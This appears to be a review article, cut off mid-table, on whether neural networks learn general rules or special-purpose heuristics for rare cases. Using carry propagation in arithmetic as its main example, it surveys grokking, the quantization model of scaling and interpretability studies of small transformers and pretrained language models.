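# Whether neural networks learn general rules for rare cases or patch them with special-purpose heuristics

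## Rare cases, general rules and special-purpose heuristics

A neural network learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights a little at a time to bring its outputs closer to the right answers. In many tasks, some inputs seldom occur in training and need a step that common inputs do not. A class of such inputs is a *rare subcase*. In addition, for example, most sums do not need a carry that runs through every digit. Adding 123,456 and 321,321 only requires summing each column separately, which gives 444,777. When adding 555,555 and 444,445, however, the rightmost column sums to 10, and the carried 1 raises the next column's sum from 9 to 10. The carry continues through every digit, giving 1,000,000.

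Suppose a network gets both sums right. It may have learned column addition with carrying. It may instead add each column by checking only the column to its right, and have a separate detector for runs of nines that overrides the usual output. Or it may have memorized an answer it saw in training. Only other inputs, such as a longer run of nines, can distinguish these possibilities. The same uncertainty applies to AI systems trained mostly on ordinary requests. Situations in which one wrong action could do serious harm are rare in that training, and good behavior may or may not extend to them.

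### A range from rules to stored answers

A *general rule* is a single learned procedure that gives the right answer on both common and rare inputs. A *special-purpose heuristic* is a learned shortcut that gives the right answer only for a limited class of inputs. A heuristic that only corrects a rare subcase is a *patch*. *Memorization* means storing the answers to individual training examples, which does not help on unseen ones.

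There is no sharp line between general rules and special-purpose heuristics. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) give the example of 42 + 57, where anyone who adds column by column still has to remember that 2 + 7 is 9 and 4 + 5 is 9. They call such remembered facts "unit rules", and they count reasoning as rule-based when the unit rules are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. The number of unit rules varies widely with the method of adding. A column-by-column adder needs 200, because there are 100 digit pairs, each with and without an incoming carry. An adder that works in blocks of two digits needs 20,000, and one that stores whole sums of two six-digit numbers needs about a trillion. Only the last is clearly too many for a training set to cover, and "reasonable size" is too vague to settle whether the two-digit adder counts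 as rule-based.

Memorization can also help a model generalize. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model can recover certain rare features that appeared only once in training and then handle combinations of them that were not in the training data. This depends on the architecture. In the image experiments, a network that took three pictures together as a single input did significantly worse.

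### Why rare subcases get little training signal

Training lowers the average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Sort the inputs into subcases, write p for how often a subcase occurs and ℓ for the loss on it, and the average is

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

Each subcase contributes to the average loss in proportion to its frequency. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to nine, so five given columns all sum to nine in about one random addition in 100,000. A network that gets all of these additions wrong can still score 99.999%. If the loss is 5 on these additions, which is very high, and 0.01 on all the others, the rare subcase adds 0.00005 to the average. Reducing the loss on the other additions by one percent would lower the average by 0.0001, twice as much as eliminating the loss on the rare ones.

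Networks usually train on small batches of examples, with their weights adjusted once per batch. In batches of 64, a subcase with frequency 1 in 100,000 appears about once in 1,560 batches, or about 19 times in 30,000 batches. Each time, it is only one of the 64 examples that determine the adjustment, and the roughly 1,560 adjustments before its next appearance may undo its effect. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) isolates the harm from such gaps by keeping a task's overall frequency fixed and varying how the examples are bunched, from one example every batch to a hundred examples every hundred batches. Models with longer gaps between bunches ended with higher loss on the task.

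A network can still learn to handle a rare subcase if common inputs train the same mechanism. The relevant frequency is then that of all inputs that use the mechanism.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

The best-developed account of which solution a network learns when several fit the data comes from research on *grokking*. Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen inputs long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

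*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. A *circuit* is a set of network components that carry out a particular computation together. Most training includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which favors the more *efficient* circuit, meaning the one that produces equally confident answers from smaller weights. The memorizing circuit forms first because it is quick to learn. The general circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, so training can still lower the total penalty by shifting weight to it from the memorizing circuit, and accuracy on unseen inputs then jumps.

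The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it must store each additional training example, whereas the general circuit already handles new examples. As a crude simplification, suppose the memorizing circuit needs an amount c of resources per example and the general circuit needs a fixed amount G. Memorizing is then more efficient until the number of examples reaches G/c, the *critical dataset size*. Below that size, the network keeps memorizing even if training runs forever.

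Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible sums. They trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and found that the networks needed larger weights to give equally confident answers as the dataset grew. For general circuits, dataset size made no difference. They also predicted an effect nobody had reported, which they named *ungrokking*. To test for it, they took networks that already generalized perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was smaller than a sharp threshold, accuracy on unseen sums fell to near zero. The threshold did not change when they varied the strength of weight decay. A network can therefore lose a general rule it has already learned if its training data become few enough to memorize with smaller weights than the rule requires.

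This account has acknowledged gaps. Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. The account also assumes a simple competition between circuits, with nothing intermediate between pure memorization and the full rule, but language models contain many circuits across that whole range.

Varma and colleagues studied whole tasks, so applying their results to a rare subcase is an extrapolation. If the subcase needs its own circuit, there must be enough examples of it to make that circuit worth learning. To study networks near the critical training-set size, Varma and colleagues used 1,500 to 2,050 sums, somewhat more than their estimate of that size. Thresholds will differ between tasks, but 19 examples is far below this range. If the subcase instead uses a rule the network has already learned from common inputs, it needs almost no extra circuitry, and a handful of examples may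 be enough, or none may be needed.

Two experiments show that training on one task can help a network with a related task for which it has little or no data. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) reports on small transformers, the network design behind today's language models, that first trained on a range of number tasks and then got twenty examples of a new one. Accuracy reached 72% on "subtract one", which is closely related to the trained task "add one", compared with zero for a network that started from scratch. Modular addition reached only 8%, least common multiples under 1%, and sorting zero, although all three were also related to tasks in the earlier training. The networks also trained on the twenty examples alone for 500 steps, whereas a rare subcase in a mixed stream of training data never gets such separate training. *Extrapolation by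 Association* (2025) found that transformers could add longer numbers than those in their addition training if they also trained on a related task, such as subtraction, at the greater length.

### The quantization model

The circuit-efficiency account assumes a fixed training set that the network sees many times. If every batch is fresh, memorizing a sum that won't reappear doesn't help, and the realistic alternative to learning a general rule is getting the sums wrong. The question is then what the network learns in the training time available.

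Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as networks and datasets grow while particular abilities appear abruptly. They propose that knowledge comes in indivisible units, *quanta*, each of which a network has either learned or not. Let the quantum with rank k matter for a fraction p_k of examples, and let learning it lower the loss on those examples from b to a. After n quanta the expected loss is

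L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …),

which is the frequency-weighted sum again. The quickest way to reduce it is to learn the quanta in order of frequency. If the frequencies fall off as a power law, with p_k proportional to k^−(α+1), the remaining excess loss falls as n^−α, a smooth curve made of many small jumps.

In the model, two things limit how far down the list of quanta a network gets. To learn a quantum, the network needs a minimum number of training examples that require it. In a single pass through the data, the number of training steps needed may also grow as 1/p_k. If a skill that one example in ten requires takes 100 steps, a skill that one in 100,000 requires would then take a million.

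Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to fit these assumptions. It has 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law, and in each one the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism can work, but little more, because networks could reuse almost nothing from one subtask in another. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption that skills are independent is doubtful, and they call the idea that everything networks learn is discrete their riskiest guess.

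### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The claim that networks learn more frequent tasks first has held up fairly well. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on 64 parity tasks of matched difficulty and found a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time at which the network learned it. Models in *Why Larger Models Learn More* also learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger models reached rarer ones. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, which suggests that the wait for rare skills is shorter than 1/p.

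The assumption that skills are learned independently has held up less well. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of language models from four families. In 54 of 76 comparisons involving composite tasks, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. Minniti and colleagues build such dependence into the theory. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network can already do, divided by its frequency. A shared rule helps the network learn a rare subcase sooner by reducing that difficulty.

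Their most telling experiment varied only how often functions appeared. Some functions ("children") were defined in terms of others ("parents"). When children appeared only slightly more often than parents, networks learned the parents first. When children appeared five times as often, networks learned most children first, which is consistent with their using a direct shortcut that bypasses the parent. Training on common cases may therefore not teach a network the rule for rare ones. If common inputs are frequent enough, the network may learn them directly and never build the component that rare inputs would have reused.

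Minniti and colleagues also trained transformers on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words. One reached 84.9% accuracy on a balanced test but only 61.7% on numbers with zeros between nonzero digits, such as 3002, for which the training set provided little evidence. Adding a training target derived from a hand-written program for the task raised these accuracies to 94.7% and 89.0%. The same architecture could evidently learn to handle such numbers much better than it did with ordinary training.

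The number of examples a model needs does not seem to be fixed, at least for small models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Above roughly 30%, recall climbed quickly. A task with a real rule, finding the slope of a line through two points, showed the same sudden onset. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, because the model's limited capacity goes wherever it reduces average loss most. Below a critical share, learning the rare material doesn't reduce loss enough to take up any of that capacity, so longer training can't make up for too small a share.

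Work on grokking has complicated the efficiency account without overturning it. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) ran 384 configurations on modular arithmetic. Doubling the fraction of sums in the training set cut the time to generalize about fourfold, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. Kataria also conjectures that weak weight decay prevents generalization however long training lasts, but the runs stopped at 150,000 steps, too early to rule out that these networks would generalize later. More data can also slow generalization. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), the number of updates needed to generalize on an algorithmic task rose again once the dataset passed an intermediate size.

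Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how fast small transformers memorize random labels and how fast they generalize on modular division. Some networks had ample capacity to memorize the training set but generalized immediately because that was faster. Across ten datasets, the model size at which grokking began closely tracked the size at which the two speeds crossed, though the crossing point overestimated it by about 48%. So efficiency affects which solution a network reaches after long training, while speed affects which solution it has learned by the time training stops. Speed is probably the tighter constraint for a subcase that appears 19 times.

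### Five kinds of test

Since correct answers alone do not reveal how a network reached them, researchers use five other sorts of evidence.

- Removing a region from training shows whether the network needs nearby examples. Hu and colleagues reason that a network with the rule should still succeed inside the hole, provided the remaining data contain everything the rule requires; they cut a square out of a grid of sums. The retrained network is a different network, however, so failure does not prove that the original lacked the rule. Success in a hole surrounded by training data says little about inputs beyond the edge.
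- Testing on amplified rare cases means building a test set that consists largely of them. A random test of 10,000 sums has about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one case with frequency 1 in 100,000, so ordinary accuracy says nothing about it. A high score on the amplified set still does not separate a rule from a good patch.
- The pattern of errors can point to a mechanism. For 555,555 + 444,445, a network that ignores carries would answer 999,990, and one whose carries travel a single column would answer 999,900. Reading errors requires no access to the network's internals, but different mechanisms can make the same mistake, and a network that makes none offers nothing to read.
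- A causal intervention changes or removes an internal activation to see whether the output depends on it. It can show that one component serves short and long carries alike, or that a separate component works only on long ones. The finding covers the inputs tried, and a backup component can hide the effect.
- Oversampling shows rare subcases in training more often than they naturally occur. If accuracy then rises, the network was short of signal and not of capacity. But oversampling can produce a patch as easily as a rule, so the rare cases need a further division: train on extra carries through four and five columns, say, and test on six.

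## Long carries in small networks trained on arithmetic

Addition suits the question well because its full rule is short and experimenters can make the rare case as rare as they like by lengthening the carry. Researchers have also traced how a carry moves from one column to the next inside some of the trained networks.

### When a carry enters a column

The columns are numbered from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Column i contains the digits aᵢ and bᵢ and receives a carry cᵢ of 0 or 1. In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) write the schoolbook method as a recursion: c₀ is 0, and cᵢ₊₁ is 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

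How a column treats an incoming carry depends only on the sum of its own two digits. If they sum to 10 or more, the column *generates* a carry, whatever arrives from the right. If they sum to exactly 9, it *propagates*: it sends a carry on if it receives one. If they sum to 8 or less it does neither, since an incoming carry raises the total to 9 at most. Write gᵢ for "column i generates" and pᵢ for "column i propagates". The carry into column 3, for example, is then

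c₃ = g₂ or (p₂ and g₁) or (p₂ and p₁ and g₀).

A carry enters a column if some column to its right generates one and every column in between propagates it. A *cascading carry* is a carry that passes through at least one propagating column.

The recursion needs one step per column, but a circuit can evaluate all the brackets in the formula at once and join them with a single "or". Two layers of logic are enough for numbers of any length, provided each unit can take enough inputs. So long carries do not in principle require a deep network, although a particular small network may still lack the parts it needs.

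A network could also predict carries by estimating size. A carry enters column i exactly when the digits to its right, read as two whole numbers, add up to at least 10ⁱ. A rough estimate shows that 623 + 814 is over 1,000, but 445 + 555 is so close to the threshold that every digit matters. These close cases are the additions with runs of columns whose digits sum to nine, so a network that estimates sizes well will get nearly all carries right but go wrong on cascades.

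Of the hundred possible digit pairs, 45 generate a carry, 10 propagate one and 45 do neither. In a five-digit addition, the chance that the units column generates a carry and all four other columns propagate it is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0045%, about one addition in 22,000. Each additional column makes a carry through every column ten times rarer. In binary, a column propagates a carry half the time, so long carries are far more common.

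### The Neural GPU

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) studies an architecture that Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in 2015. The Neural GPU applies the same local operations to the whole input as many times as the input has symbols. Longer additions therefore get more steps with the same weights, enough for a carry to travel the whole length of the number.

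The networks trained on 20-digit numbers and got every digit right in more than 99% of random 100-digit additions. But in binary they typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns, and in decimal most became unreliable after 6. These failures barely affect accuracy on random tests, because only about one random 100-digit decimal addition in 24,000 contains a carry that passes through six or more nines.

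Carries of 20 binary columns and of 6 decimal columns are about equally frequent, at roughly one in a million. Their rarity in the training data may explain why the carry mechanism stopped at those lengths, though perhaps not entirely, because the binary limit also matches the length of the training numbers.

Price and colleagues then added training examples with long carries. The resulting network could usually carry across 20 columns, the most that 20-digit numbers allow, but not across 30, which was longer than any carry in the added examples. This result is consistent with both a patch and a general rule that the network applies less reliably over longer distances.

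The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, strongly affected how well networks handled long carries. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each resulting network began to get more than half of its answers wrong. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 digits for another 5.5%, with almost none in between. A 20-digit number cannot contain a 33-digit carry, so the networks in the second group had learned something that worked on carries well beyond any in their training examples. The gap suggests that there are two distinct kinds of solution, and training on ordinary sums usually led to the worse one.

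About 1% of all seeds produced a network that could carry through at least 52 digits, and even the best network reached only 112. Price and colleagues extrapolated from this tail that finding a network able to carry through 1,000 digits would take around 200 million attempts.

Their multiplication networks failed haphazardly on some zero-padded products, and all of them failed on long carries. One network with near-perfect accuracy on random 100-digit factors computed 2 × 2 correctly but got it wrong when 99 zeros preceded each 2. Another failed on 38 of the 100 single-digit products when zeros preceded the digits. Networks with different seeds failed on different zero-padded products, so averaging several networks removes these errors but not the errors on long carries.

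### A three-column window

The Neural GPU study reports only the network's behavior. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, worked out the mechanism inside a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers. Its three *attention heads* are components that move information between positions in the sequence. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it must produce the leading digit first, even though that digit may depend on a carry from the units column.

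For each answer digit, the three heads look at three neighboring columns.

- One head supplies the last digit of the sum in the column being answered, which has ten possible values.
- A second head reports on the column to the right, which may sum to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The remaining head looks one column further right and reports only whether that column generates a carry.

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez believe that the network's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, stores the right digit for each combination, though they did not test this. To measure each head's role, they replaced its output with its average. On sums without carries, replacing the first head in the list raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

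With this window the network can add 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one nine, but it cannot reliably add 445 + 555. The thousands digit depends on a carry from the units column, three places to the right, and the window covers only the hundreds and the tens, which both sum to 9. Followed exactly, the pseudocode that Quirke and Barez give for the network produces 0 instead of 1,000, because it misses the carry into the thousands digit. The other three digits are correct.

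Such sums are about as frequent as the network's errors. A carry passes through two or more nines in 1.35% of random five-digit additions. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024; other versions differ in title and partly in content) lists 12,621 errors per million for the one-layer network, or 1.26%. If the test sums were random, the window accounts for almost all of these errors.

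The window appears in more than one training run. Quirke and Barez trained a second network with a different seed, optimizer and answer format, and it also handled single nines but failed on longer runs of nines. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition. Its loss was noisiest on cascading carries, and again each head covered only three adjacent columns. Some pretrained language models seem to look ahead by only one column.

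A lack of rare examples was not the cause either. Quirke and Barez had already raised the share of cascades in the training data, and the network still learned the window. Quirke, Neo and Barez raised the share further, which made training faster but did not lower the loss. Giving the single layer four or five heads did not help, although five heads could have covered all five columns. Extra text before the answer, which gives the network more steps to compute, made no difference, and neither did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest network that did substantially better had two layers with three heads each.

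Two layers of logic are enough to compute any carry, but a one-layer transformer apparently could not learn to combine the columns in its single round of attention. Its failure on cascading carries looks like a limit of capacity. Limited capacity does not explain the Neural GPU's failures, since a few of the 1,121 seeds produced networks of the same design that carried through dozens of columns.

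### Chaining the columns

The two-layer networks do something closer to the carry formula. Quirke and colleagues found that these networks classify every column as a definite carry (a sum of 10 or more), a possible carry (exactly 9), or no carry (8 or less). A second operation chains the classes together, giving each possible carry the result from the column to its right and leaving the other two classes unchanged.

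In 44444 + 55556, the units sum to 10, a definite carry. The tens sum to 9, a possible carry, which the carry from the units makes definite. The same happens in the hundreds, thousands and ten-thousands, so the carry reaches the leading digit and the total is 100,000. If the last digit of the second number is 5 instead of 6, the units also sum to 9, no column carries, and every digit of the answer changes, giving 99,999.

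The network begins working out the carries before it has read the whole question. The five-digit network that Quirke and colleagues mapped in most detail classifies the hundreds column as soon as it has read the hundreds digit of the second number, then does the same for the tens. When it reads the last digit, it combines the tens and units. At the equals sign, it classifies the two highest columns and completes the chain of carries just before it writes the leading digit.

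Several kinds of evidence support this account. The activations of the relevant heads fall into three clusters that match the three classes. Replacing a head's output with its average causes errors in the answer digits that should depend on that head. When Quirke and colleagues copied a head's activation from one addition into another, the answers changed as expected. They examined the feed-forward layers less closely, and only suppose that these layers do the chaining.

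Quirke and colleagues trained seven such networks for numbers of five, six or ten digits, with extra cascades in the training data. Six made no errors in a million test questions, and the seventh made two. For the ten-digit network, this result alone would be weak evidence that it handles the longest carries, because a carry that starts in the units and passes through all nine other columns occurs only once in more than two billion random additions. Stronger evidence comes from edge cases that Quirke and colleagues wrote by hand and kept out of training.

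They report no two-layer network trained without the extra cascades, so it is unclear how much the oversampling contributed. Their five-digit network was trained on nearly two million additions in 30,000 batches. At the frequency worked out above, ordinary sampling would have included about 86 full cascades, which may or may not have been enough for the network to learn to handle them.

### Rule or patches

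Quirke and colleagues conclude that the network builds a specific circuit for each edge case and that these circuits share intermediate results. The separate circuits sound like a set of patches, but the sharing makes them sound like parts of a rule.

The answer digits share much of the carry computation. Disabling one head at the position of the last question digit, where the network combines the tens and units, harmed four of the six answer digits. Quirke and colleagues had first guessed that the network evaluates the carry formula separately for each answer digit, with a separate term for each length of cascade. That would have been much more like a set of patches, but they dropped the idea because the network seemed to have too few active components for it.

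One detail does look like a patch. The hundreds digit depends on the carry out of the tens column, which the network has already computed correctly while reading the question. Yet the network computes a cruder value from the tens digits alone, and uses the earlier one only where the two differ. Quirke and colleagues think it learned the crude version early in training, when that was good enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the correction later. The correction uses the output of the chain, which covers cascades of every length that can reach that column, so adding this patch gave the network the general rule.

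By the unit-rule standard of Hu and colleagues, these networks qualify as rule-based. Each column needs a table that sorts 100 digit pairs into three classes, plus nine combinations for the chaining step. Five columns need only a few hundred entries to cover ten billion possible additions. Nobody has tried the more demanding test of leaving one length of cascade out of these networks' training and then testing them on it. Quirke and colleagues raised the frequency of every edge case they knew of, so their networks were trained on all of them.

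*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) gives independent evidence that the same parts of a network handle ordinary and cascading carries. Kruthoff trained two-layer transformers on three-digit addition with totals below 1,000. These networks also separate column sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more and treat a sum of 9 as a special case. The second layer's attention determines where a carry is needed, and the feed-forward part that follows adds it.

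When Kruthoff disabled that last part, accuracy on the hundreds digit fell to 14% in sums where only the tens column generated a carry, and to 12% in sums where a carry from the units had to pass through a nine in the tens. In both cases, adding 1 to the incorrect hundreds digits corrected nearly all of them, so the network had done the rest of the addition and left out the carry. If the network used a separate heuristic for cascades, disabling this part should have left those sums intact, or at least affected them differently.

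A cascade in three-digit addition is short, though, and the mechanism does not extend to longer numbers by itself. Kruthoff's networks could add six-digit numbers only after further training on them, or if the original training included a few longer sums. The transformers of Quirke and colleagues also handle a fixed number of digits, with a different set of components for each position. These networks are general only in the sense that they are correct on every run of nines that fits within the trained length. However, Dawes and colleagues report that even simple networks can generalize to numbers far longer than those in their training when the input format and the way of carrying suit them.

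A network can reuse components for addition and subtraction. Subtraction has its own rare case, a borrow that runs through many zeros, as in 100,000 − 1. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained addition network into a larger network and trained it on both operations, with four subtractions for every addition. In one six-digit network, 42 of the 48 copied components still helped with addition and 40 also helped with subtractions that have a positive answer, so many helped with both operations.

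A ten-digit network that learned both addition and subtraction from scratch failed on 295 subtractions per million. One that started from the addition weights failed on 7, after a third fewer training steps. These are single runs with different seeds and slightly different designs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the evidence that training on a related task can make up for scarce data. The addition weights were useful as a starting point that the network could adapt, but keeping them fixed made the results worse. When Quirke and colleagues restored all the copied weights every 100 steps, the resulting six-digit network failed on 3,120 subtractions per million.

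### Learning from the top digit down

How a network handles carries also depends on what it learns first. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer transformers with about ten million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. A person would start with the units, because carries move leftward. The networks learned in this order even when the answer was written backwards, units first, which should make it easier to start with the units. Larger networks learned the digits in the same order.

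Zhao and colleagues explain this by what a network can predict from limited information. The leading digit of one of the numbers being added partly predicts the leading digit of the total. A lower digit alone gives no information about the answer digit in its column, because the other digits being added there are random. It becomes informative once the network has partly learned to predict the carry out of that column, which shows up in the answer's digits further left. In one experiment, they replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random one. With answers written backwards, the network then failed to learn any of the lower digits, although their labels were still correct. It also failed when all the labels were correct but training ignored errors in the thousands digit.

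The partly trained networks behaved as if they were estimating the total. Their answers were off by up to several hundred early in training, then by tens, and then by a few. This estimation is the size-based shortcut for carries, which should cause errors when the total is close to a round number.

Zhao and colleagues tested sums with heavy carrying separately from sums near a multiple of 1,000. Their "hard carry" test requires the largest possible carry out of every column, as in 999 + 999. With two numbers, most columns in this test produce a carry without needing one from the right. Their "edge" test uses totals within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, such as 890 + 109, which usually involve runs of nines. On two-number addition, the networks scored 99.99% on hard carries and 98.03% on edge totals. They made about 200 times as many errors on the edge test, so the difficulty lies in long dependencies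 between columns rather than the number of carries. With four numbers, where a column can pass on a carry of up to 3, the scores fell to 95.17% on hard carries and 95.25% on edge totals.

These failures are modest, and edge totals are only moderately rare. They make up about one in 200 random sums of two numbers below 1,000, so training included plenty of them. Zhao and colleagues tested networks that were more than 97% accurate on ordinary sums, which leaves open how far the edge scores fell below the networks' normal accuracy.

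Not all networks learn the digits in top-down order. The one-layer networks of Quirke and Barez and of Qiu and colleagues learned the units digit first by a wide margin, as expected, since it is the only digit that never needs a carry. Those networks added two numbers, but the number of addends alone cannot explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues also found the top-down order with two. Depth and training setup differ as well, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

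### Multiplication

When two numbers are added, each carry is either 0 or 1. In long multiplication, a column adds up several products of digits, so the carry can be much larger. If a column's digit products sum to S and the incoming carry is γ, the column's digit in the answer is the last digit of S + γ, and the outgoing carry is (S + γ)/10, rounded down. For two four-digit factors, the thousands column adds four products and the columns on either side add three each, and the middle columns receive the largest carries. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) attributes transformers' difficulty with multiplication to long-range dependencies such as those created by carries.

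The learning order fits that diagnosis. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, they learned the digits of the answer from both ends toward the middle. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found the same order for products of two four-digit numbers, with the two middle digits learned last.

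Satariyan and colleagues trained small transformers to write the product directly, with no intermediate steps. Because random factors seldom produce many carries, they skewed the training data to include plenty of examples with each number of carrying columns, from none to seven. Even with these data, the network got only 1% of products right when the digits were written next to each other. With a space between neighboring digits, three networks with different seeds got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

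Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives the network a position used only to predict the next answer digit. In the compact format, the position of one digit must both represent that digit and predict the next. But spaces also add positions, and so computation, and they change how the columns line up. They did not separate these effects, and they ran the compact format only once.

Satariyan and colleagues found the carry in the best network at the space before each answer digit. For the thousands column, the activations at that position lie on a ring, ordered by the size of the incoming carry. To check that the network uses this state, they copied it between pairs of multiplications with different carries but nearly always the same column sum S. If the network reads the carry from that position, the answer digit should change to the one the copied carry implies. When they copied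 the state after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed as predicted in 84% of cases for one pair of carry values. In a wider test over two networks and several differences between carries, the digit shifted by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

The result is less clear-cut for some other middle columns, where the network first computes the carry at a neighboring position and copying a single state only partly transfers it. The matched pairs also cannot show whether the network stores γ or the column total S + γ. Either would be an intermediate result of the real algorithm, and the one-layer addition networks had no such result for a long cascade.

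The remaining errors were almost all off by one and concentrated in the middle digits. A network without a carry mechanism would miss by more, so this network seems to have computed the carry but read it slightly wrong. Carry-rich data was not enough without a suitable format. Satariyan and colleagues report no spaced network trained on uniformly random factors, so their results leave open whether a suitable format would be enough on its own. When the network could write out its intermediate steps, it reached 100% within 13,000 training steps.

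## Carries in pretrained language models

Small transformers can learn to handle cascading carries almost without error if their training data contain enough of them. Quirke, Neo and Barez confirmed this with more networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, a later version of their 2024 study. A pretrained language model, by contrast, learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast general collection, where sums are rare and long carries are much rarer.

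Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. Some models, such as Mistral-7B and the Gemma 2 family, write numbers one digit at a time, while Llama 3 models write up to three digits per token. A model that answers without writing out steps has to work out any carry into the first token internally, as the small transformers do.

### A bag of heuristics

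In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal computations of four language models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of their results come from Llama 3 8B, which treats each number up to 1,000 as one token and so produces these answers in a single step.

Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. While the model worked on one problem, they replaced the output of a single component with its output on another problem, and measured how far the model's output shifted toward the other problem's answer. Only a few attention heads had much effect, and these copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with its average output,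 the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favored the correct answer.

A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each one becomes active on certain inputs and raises or lowers the scores of possible output tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer the problems for any one operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons over all pairs of numbers and found simple patterns in many of the plots. One neuron was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, while others responded to a number's size or to whether it was even. An automatic procedure compared the problems that activated each neuron most with the problems that fit each pattern. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern.

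The model answers 226 − 68 correctly because many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and no single neuron computes the result. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. If another neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both, and other neurons can separate those three.

By disabling neurons, Nikankin and colleagues confirmed that the patterns affect accuracy. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen to fit each problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

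Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a *bag of heuristics*. In their view, it is not a general algorithm, because the neurons contribute independently, in no particular order, and the result is sometimes wrong. They also distinguish it from memorization, since each neuron responds to a broad class of problems rather than individual ones. The heuristics developed gradually during training. The researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism, whereas in grokking a general circuit replaces a memorizing one.

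The study by Nikankin and colleagues provides little evidence about carries. They looked for the circuit using only problems that the model answered correctly, and they did not test cascading carries separately. On problems that the model got wrong, there were still many matching neurons, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker. The case against an algorithm also depends on how one labels the neurons. A neuron that responds to the last digit of a result could be an isolated shortcut or one part of column addition. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories and that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

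### Looking one column ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) mainly studies models with single-digit tokens. It proposes that such a model, when writing a digit of the answer, checks only the next column to the right for a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens column sums to 13, so it sends a carry to the hundreds whether or not it receives one, and the first digit must be 4. In 147 + 255, the tens column sums to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units column produces a carry. A model that checks only the tens column has to guess between 3 and 4.

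To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 additions that cover every way a carry can affect the hundreds digit. The table gives each model's accuracy on that digit.

| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less, no carry from units | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
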